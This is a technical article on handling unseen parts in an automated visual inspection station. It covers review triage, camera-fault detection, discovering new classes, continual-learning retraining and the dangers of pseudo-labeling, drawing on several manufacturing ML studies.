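The system needs to know which failure patterns resemble each other. It describes each map with 23 numbers, which record how far the failed chips lie from the centre, how they are spread around the edge and what shape they form. For each class j, it fits a probability distribution qⱼ to the descriptions φ of the training maps. It then measures how poorly class k explains the maps of class j:

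d(j→k) = average over maps of class j of [ln qⱼ(φ) − ln qₖ(φ)]

A small d means that maps of class j closely resemble maps of class k. The system converts the d values into similarity weights A(j,k), which add up to 0.2 over the seven other defect classes. If all seven were equally similar to class j, each would have a weight of about 0.029. Training also uses these weights to give similar classes a small share of the target probability.

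For a new map, let p₁ be the highest class probability, and let A be the weight between the two most likely classes. The rule is:

- if p₁ is at least 95%, assign the label automatically;
- if p₁ is below 95% and A is at least 0.015, offer the two most likely labels;
- otherwise, send the map for full review.

Chu and Chung tested the system on WM-811K, a public collection of wafer maps with eight failure patterns and a "no pattern" class. Each of four test runs covered about 34,600 maps:

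| Action | Share of maps | Most likely label correct | Correct label among the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic label | 94.2% | 99.75% | Not reported |
| Two labels | 1.9% | 77.1% | 95.2% |
| Full review | 3.8% | 74.1% | 96.1% |

Of the maps sent for full review, 59% had no failure pattern, and "no pattern" was always among their top two labels. The system never offers "no pattern" as one of two candidates, because an engineer would then have only one specific pattern to check, so the last column doesn't show that full review is unnecessary. A simpler rule, which offered two labels whenever their combined probability reached 95%, produced more pairs, but only 24.8% of them consisted of two failure patterns.

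Chu and Chung assumed that a full review costs 1, a choice between two labels costs 0.2 and a wrong automatic label costs 10. The average cost per map was then 0.0656, 19% less than the 0.0810 without the two-label option. But this calculation assigns no cost to the 4.8% of pairs that lack the correct label. If engineers always chose one of the two labels and each resulting error also cost 10, the saving would fall to about 8%. A "neither" button could recover some of the lost saving.

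The researchers assumed the costs and didn't test the system with engineers, so the real saving could be larger or smaller. The system also handles only known patterns. If it gives a new pattern a 99% probability of belonging to some known class, as happens with the spacer at the station, it labels the pattern automatically. A plant would therefore need to check a novelty score first and offer two labels only for parts that look familiar, such as the screw that could be M14 or M20.

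### Checks that don't need a person

The station can also gather more information before it calls a reviewer. *工程·新视界｜从“报警”到“判断”* (2026), an article on the Chinese science-news site 科学网 (ScienceNet), summarises a 2026 review of "agentic manufacturing visual inspection". In this approach, a system records what it has observed about a part and which questions remain open, then chooses its next step. It can take another image from a different angle or in different light, look up normal examples and process documents, measure the part or ask a person. It then decides whether it has enough evidence or needs another check.

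Measurement is especially useful for unseen parts because it doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned. The plant has the dimensions of its five known types. If every flange is 12 millimetres thick and the new part is 8, the part isn't a normal flange, even if the network has no feature for the difference. A size estimate can also separate the two screws, as in Gupta and colleagues' tests with a depth camera. But a spacer with the same dimensions as a flange would pass this check.

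Some measurements require moving the part. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026) addresses factories that make many products in small numbers. It proposes using the specification to work out which features need measuring, and turning the part when any are hidden. This would take too long for every part on the belt, but it might be practical for parts in the side tray.

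An extra view helps most when the system chooses it well. *ADClaw* (2026) describes an inspection agent and compares evenly spaced views, views that cover as much new surface as possible, and views of the suspicious region. Aiming at the suspicious region seemed particularly useful when the agent could take only a few views.

If automatic checks cleared half of the station's false flags without clearing any unseen parts, the daily number of reviews would fall from 1,044 to about 545. Unseen parts would rise from 4% to 8% of the queue, which should make them easier for reviewers to notice. The plant would need to test the checks on unseen parts, though, because each check is another chance to accept a spacer by mistake.

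### Where the part waits

No reviewer can assess a part before it reaches the gate, so the simplest response to a single flag is to divert the part to a side tray and keep the belt moving.

When a reviewer confirms an unseen part, others from the same delivery may already be in the flange chute, so the plant should hold the whole batch of flanges until someone has checked it. Stopping the line makes sense if a wrong part could injure someone or damage the next machine, or if the camera has failed and the station is flagging almost everything.

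The tray lets reviewers work in sessions. See and colleagues warn that automation can turn inspectors into passive monitors, who find it harder to stay alert. They also cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection. If the station runs around the clock, a flag arrives about every 83 seconds, so a reviewer who handles each one as it comes spends most of the time waiting. At 10 seconds per review, two sessions of about an hour and a half would cover a day's flags. If each review took a minute, as it did for the foil tabs at Sandia, the same flags would take more than 17 hours.

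When no reviewer is available, the safe default is to leave the part in the tray without a label. The station shouldn't fall back on the classifier's guess after a time limit, because that would send the spacer to the flange chute. Waiting usually causes little disruption, because the tray holds only about 1% of the day's production.

The tray has to be large enough to hold the parts flagged while no one is reviewing them. An eight-hour shift would produce about 350 flags, or about 450 if the true false-flag rate were 1.3%. A delivery of 500 spacers could add another 230. If the tray fills up, the station should stop feeding parts onto the belt.

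Other plants may need a different default for flagged parts. An almond sorter can't hold thousands of doubtful kernels for a person to check, but it can blow them off the belt, though some good ones will be lost. Where a wrong label does little harm, the plant can accept the classifier's guess. The plant should choose the default for each product in advance, so that the outcome doesn't depend on whatever an unattended machine happens to do.

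## What happens after review: finding the cause and updating the classifier

A reviewer who takes a spacer out of the side tray has dealt with one part, but more may be on their way. The plant also needs to know why the station flagged it, because the usual causes call for different responses:

| Cause | Typical signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen part | It matches none of the known types | Name it and collect images |
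| Damaged known part | The type is clear but the condition isn't normal | Decide whether to use, rework or scrap it |
| Shifted image | The part looks normal in the hand but strange on the screen | Repair or clean the camera or lighting |
| False flag | Part and image both look ordinary | Keep the image, with its correct label, as training data |

The plant should rule out a camera fault first, because images from a faulty camera make poor training data. The flag rate can help identify a fault, and *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) treats a sudden change in it as a reason to investigate. The cause may be harmless, since new yarn lots, dye batches and patterns change how normal carpet looks. The paper therefore recommends refreshing the images of normal carpet on a schedule.

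Damage is hard to judge automatically until someone has identified the part. The damage classifiers that Bauer and colleagues tested on gearbox parts did much worse on unfamiliar types of part. A single anomaly detector for many part types is much harder to build than a detector for one type, and using a separate detector for each type requires another method to identify the type first.

False flags are useful for training, but they don't belong in the held-out set that determines the threshold. Suppose the station adds 1,000 of them to its 1,000 random held-out images. A 1% target now puts the threshold at the 20th-highest of 2,000 scores, about 1,010 of which are above the old threshold. Only about 2% of the earlier false flags would still exceed the new threshold, so the false-flag rate would drop from 1% to about 0.02%, and many more unseen parts would pass without review.

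### Detecting a camera fault without labels

Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues from the research institute Fraunhofer IAO and the carmaker Audi tested whether a plant can detect camera faults from unlabelled images (*Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, 2023). They used 6,131 photographs of normal and faulty parts from a press shop. They compared a batch of new images with the training images and raised an alarm if a statistical test gave a p-value below 5%.

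Each image contained over three million numbers, so the team first reduced the images to features from a network that hadn't been trained on these parts, features from the plant's own classifier, the classifier's softmax probabilities, or just its final labels.

They combined each of these with two tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time and measures the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. Because running many comparisons makes a false positive more likely, they divided the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares all the numbers together. It measures a distance between the two groups, then shuffles images between them to see how often a distance at least as large occurs by chance.

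| Experiment | New images | Result for the eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same mixture as the training images | No false alarms |
| 2 | Six simulated camera and lighting faults | All faults detected, except that MMD with softmax probabilities missed overexposure |
| 3 | Faulty parts only | All raised an alarm |
| 4 | A type of camera absent from training | All raised an alarm |

The simulated faults were two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, underexposure and overexposure. Jin and colleagues used the KS test on softmax probabilities to find the smallest batch that revealed all six. The test detected noise and blur with no more than 200 images, underexposure with 500 and overexposure with 600. The p-value for overexposure was 55% with 500 images and 2% with 600. This sudden drop may partly reflect which images were in each batch, so 600 is only a rough guide. They recommend at least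 600 images and found the results more precise above 1,000.

At the illustrative station, a batch of 600 parts passes in about nine minutes, which makes 167 batches a day. A 5% limit would cause about eight false alarms a day. A limit of 0.02% would reduce this to about one a month but would probably require larger batches.

In the third experiment, every combination raised an alarm when the camera was fine and only the mixture of parts had changed. This is a weakness, because a long run of gears could do the same at the station. One solution is to photograph the same reference part at the start of every shift, since any change in its image must come from the camera, the lighting or the part's position.

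An alarm also doesn't show whether the change harms the classifier, a question Jin and colleagues leave to later work. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) comes closer to measuring harm. It uses a CUSUM chart, which accumulates small deviations over time, to check whether a classifier is still well calibrated. The method doesn't need access to the network, but it needs correct labels, which reviewers could supply by checking a small random sample of accepted parts.

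### From repeated flags to a new class

If the camera works and reviewers keep answering "none of these", the station may need a new class. The process has five steps:

1. Group the images that look alike.
2. Have an expert inspect each group and name it.
3. Retrain the classifier on images of the new type and the old ones.
4. Test the old types for lost accuracy.
5. Update the novelty score and reset the threshold.

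Grouping is difficult because nobody knows how many new types there are. *ProtoAnomalyNCD* (2025) notes that methods for discovering new classes usually need this number in advance, but it estimates the number by comparing typical examples of the known and new classes. Zhao and colleagues avoid needing the number by forming groups one at a time as wafers arrive.

The WaferHDC system describes each wafer map with 202 numbers, such as the density and position of the failed chips. It mixes these at random into 1,024 new numbers, rounds each to a level from 0 to 8, and writes the level as a row of ones followed by zeros. With five bits, for example, level 1 is 10000 and level 4 is 11110, so the codes differ in three places, the same as the difference between the levels. Each wafer becomes a string of 8,192 bits, and the distance between two wafers is the number of bits that differ.

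The first stage compares a new wafer with ten typical normal patterns and with up to 2,000 individual normal wafers. If the wafer is too far from either, the second stage compares it with established failure groups and then with temporary candidate groups. A wafer that matches none of these groups starts a new candidate group.

A candidate becomes an established group when it has enough wafers, is clearly abnormal on average and is sufficiently uniform. To measure uniformity, the system only has to store how many of a candidate's n wafers have a one at each bit position j. If that count is cⱼ, the spread is

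r = sum over all bits of 2cⱼ(n − cⱼ)/n²

A bit that is the same for all ten wafers adds 0, and a bit that is split five to five adds 0.5. The system can therefore discard the data for individual wafers and still update the group. It can also recognise the pattern again without retraining.

Zhao and colleagues tested WaferHDC on WM-811K, treating all eight failure patterns as unknown. The first stage rejected 93.5% of the defective wafers. They scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which averages 0% for random grouping and is 100% for a perfect match with the true patterns. The strictest version of the system reached 56.8%, 13.3 percentage points above the best existing online method.

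Other settings put more of the defective wafers into groups but made the groups less pure:

| Version | Defective wafers placed in a group | Adjusted Rand index | Normal wafers wrongly placed in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Not stated | 56.8% | 0.14% |
| Balanced | 58.7% | Not stated | 0.66% |
| Aggressive | 76.4% | 50.1% | 3.24% |

Even the lowest contamination rate could be a problem when unseen parts are rare. At the station, 0.14% of the known parts is 140 a day, which is more than the total number of unseen parts. The station should therefore group only images that a reviewer has already marked "none of these". The test was also easier than conditions on some real production lines, because the failure patterns appeared in separate phases.

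Grouping images of parts would require different measurements from those used for wafer maps, most likely a neural network's features. If these features don't capture the spacer's groove, spacers and unfamiliar flanges could end up in the same group. An expert who has some of the physical parts can split such a group, or merge two groups that show the same spacer lying flat and standing on its edge.

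### Retraining without losing the old types

*A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection* (Sun, Al Kontar and colleagues, 2022) describes a full cycle from detection to retraining. The system sends suspected new defect types to an inspection station for labelling. Until there are enough images of a new type to add it as a class, the system uses them to train the detector, which then finds more of that type.

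The detector doesn't have to find every example of a new part type. If 10,000 arrive and it misses half, inspectors still have 5,000 to label. In a test on 3D scans of a wooden part, it found 62% of the samples with a rough texture and 71% of those with long cracks, both new to it. After two rounds of retraining, the classifier correctly identified 93.25% of test samples from the normal surface and four defect types.

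That accuracy is probably overstated. Sun and colleagues created 10,000 samples per class by repeatedly sampling small areas of the scanned part, so training and test samples could overlap. They also assumed the inspection station makes no mistakes. The station in the example would take months to collect thousands of images of one new type, unless a large delivery arrived.

Training only on the new images could make the network worse at recognising the old types, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sun and colleagues keep 3,000 of the 8,000 old training samples per type and add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

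loss = classification loss + λ · sum over k of Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ,old)²

Here θₖ is one of the network's weights, θₖ,old is its value before retraining, and Fₖ estimates how much the old predictions depend on that weight. The penalty mostly restricts changes to the important weights, so the others can still change as the network learns the new type. The full loss also has terms that train the network to separate known defects from a set of outlier images.

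In *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on features from four of its depths. They divided their gearbox images into five groups of parts and trained on one group after another, mixing in 25, 250 or 1,000 old images each time. With few old images, this method caused less forgetting than retraining the whole network. With 1,000, full retraining was slightly better for three of the four networks, by one percentage point at most. Choosing the old images at random, with equal numbers from each class, worked nearly as well as more complicated selection methods.

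Keeping the network fixed also helps novelty detection. The stored features of old images remain valid, so a nearest-neighbour score only needs the features of the new type added. This experiment still used the labels OK and not OK, so it didn't test adding a part type.

*InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detectors that keep learning, found that performance depends on the order in which new products arrive. It notes that public data don't include changes such as new inspection hardware or long-term shifts in labelling. A plant therefore has to test each update on its own parts.

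The test needs enough images of every old type. With 1,000 images of a type and 98% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so a one-point drop is only just noticeable. Running the old and new classifiers on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Average accuracy can also hide a problem, for example if the new classifier labels many flanges as spacers but improves on gears and screws.

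Retraining changes the network's scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. Spacers are now known parts too, so the new held-out set has to include them in roughly the proportion expected on the belt. The engineers then recompute any stored class averages, score the held-out images and choose the threshold as before.

### The danger of retraining on the classifier's own labels

Reviewers see only about 1% of the parts. In self-training, the station would retrain the classifier on the labels it gave the other 99%, called pseudo-labels. At a miss rate of 54.6%, this would add about 55 mislabeled images of unseen parts to the training data every day.

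*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that pseudo-labeling assigns objects from new classes to known ones because training has no "unknown" label. In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026), most correct pseudo-labels appeared early in training and the overconfident labels for unknown objects came later, so longer training could make the problem worse.

The novelty score can also become less reliable. If it measures the distance to the 50th-nearest training image, and 50 spacers have entered the training data as flanges, there will be 50 nearly identical training images close to the next spacer, and it will score as familiar. At the same miss rate, about 92 spacers are enough for 50 to get through.

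In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) propose a two-stage filter. The first stage removes images whose confidence is low after temperature scaling. The second removes images that look too different from the original training data. It summarises each image with features from an autoencoder and a histogram of its pixel values, then uses an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, to decide which images to keep.

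They tested the filter on printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles, using images from periods when the classifiers had performed badly. The table shows the F1 scores:

| Training | Sticks, original images | Sticks, production images | Bottles, original images | Bottles, production images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| All pseudo-labels | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
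| Filtered pseudo-labels | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Unfiltered retraining made the bottle classifier worse on both sets of images. Filtering prevented this, but the gains were limited. The stick classifier improved on production images but lost 5.2 points on the original ones. Its 59.7% was still far below the 90% the engineers required before deployment.

Abbassi and colleagues report that fewer than 9% of the production images passed the filter with a wrong label. But the filter also removed many correctly labelled images, so about 15% of the labels left for training were wrong. Without the filter, about 24% of the labels for sticks and 33% of those for bottles would have been wrong.

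A damaged ink dispenser had smudged the sticks, so the first step should have been to repair the printer. The bottles had a new kind of defect and were lit differently. The filter discarded most of the bottles with the new defect, which protected the classifier but also prevented it from learning the defect. Abbassi and colleagues conclude that their classifiers can't learn new defects without human verification.

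Later work shows that ordinary accuracy tests can miss the damage. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 unlabelled ones, then added images of other classes to the unlabelled set. When half the set was near OOD images from CIFAR-100, one method's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 64.3% and another's fell from 71.3% to 62.5%. When only a tenth of the set was from CIFAR-100, the second method's accuracy fell to 71.0%, a drop well within the variation between runs.

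At the station, where one part in a thousand is unseen, a test on known parts would probably not reveal a problem. Chen and colleagues recommend also measuring how unevenly the predictions are spread over the classes. When house numbers made up half the unlabelled set, this measure rose almost fourfold for the second method, while accuracy fell by less than one point. The station could compare the number of parts labelled "flange" with the number it expected to receive, but this would reveal spacers only if a large delivery of them arrived.

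Another check is to search the training data for wrong labels. Bauer and colleagues trained networks on four fifths of their gearbox images, predicted the labels of the remaining fifth and inspected the mismatches by hand. After several rounds, mismatches had fallen from 1,161 to 390. They then reviewed 635 images with low-confidence predictions and changed 106 labels. This method works well for isolated errors, but if the data contain many spacers labelled "flange", the networks will learn to predict that label too and the check will miss the errors.

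Retraining is safer when it uses only labels that a person has confirmed, with a second check on new classes because reviewers also make mistakes. For the known types, reviewers can label a random sample of accepted parts. Once the spacer class exists, the plant can also run the new classifier over its stored images to find spacers that the old one may have accepted as flanges.

### A system that links the steps

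Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, describes a system that links OOD detection, drift detection and a store of images for retraining. Mascha developed it at the lighting manufacturer Osram for a line that inspects laser welds. The original classifier was trained on about 14,700 images, but after it went live, new defects appeared, such as two weld beads at once, and mechanical variations shifted the image.

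VMLC adds an autoencoder to the classifier and uses its reconstruction error as the novelty score. It compares this score with two limits:

- The specification limit applies to each image. If the score exceeds it, the system flags the image, an expert labels it and it goes into a buffer.
- The control limit applies to the average score of a batch, such as 50 images. It lies three standard deviations above the normal batch average.

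The second limit detects changes too small to notice in one image. Suppose normal images have an average score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The average of 50 images has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the control limit is 2.15. A slightly crooked camera that adds 0.3 to every score raises the batch average to 2.3 and sets off the alarm, while a typical image stays below a specification limit of about 2.7.

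When the batch average is too high, the system requests a repair. If it is too high again soon afterwards, the system treats the repair as unsuccessful and requests retraining. It also requests retraining when the buffer is full. After retraining, it empties the buffer and recalculates both limits.

Mascha tested the drift alarm by gradually shifting and rotating the weld images. A requested repair restored the original position:

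| Repair policy | Repairs | Accuracy, averaged over good and defective welds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63.5% |
| Fixed interval | 4 | 84.9% |
| VMLC | 4 | 96.2% |
| Alarm based on the classifier's confidence | 14 | 96.2% |
| After every batch | 147 | 96.5% |

VMLC needed far fewer repairs than the confidence alarm to reach the same accuracy. In a real plant, a repair may not remove the whole error, and a batch of unfamiliar parts could lead to a needless repair before anyone considers retraining.

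A second test added about 7,500 images from another camera set-up. Accuracy was 79.6% without retraining, 89.6% after retraining on randomly chosen images and 92.6% after retraining on the first 500 that VMLC had rejected. These were shifted images of known parts. Mascha also tested handwritten digits, treating three of them as new classes. Retraining on VMLC's selection and on a random one gave the same accuracy, 95.3%. Nearly a third of those images showed new digits, so the random selection also contained many of them. At the station, 500 random images would usually contain no unseen part, so the novelty score would make a much larger difference.

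The system had been running in production for more than a year. Mascha reports that repeated retraining reduced wrong labels by several orders of magnitude but gives no counts.

VMLC infers the cause from whether a repair helps. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) tried to identify the cause directly in wildlife photographs. Low logits suggested a new species or behaviour, and unusual values in an early layer suggested new lighting or weather. A second classifier combined these signals to predict the type of novelty.

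The system separated night images from ordinary ones perfectly, but its AUROC was 83% for new species and only 56% for fog. In one trial that contained nothing new, it raised a false alarm and requested 570 needless labels. Retraining raised its F1 score for new species only from 5% to 7%, mainly because the system failed completely on the rare ones. Factory images vary less, so the signals may work better on them. For now, though, a plant should show the signals to the reviewer, who can decide between a repair and a new class.
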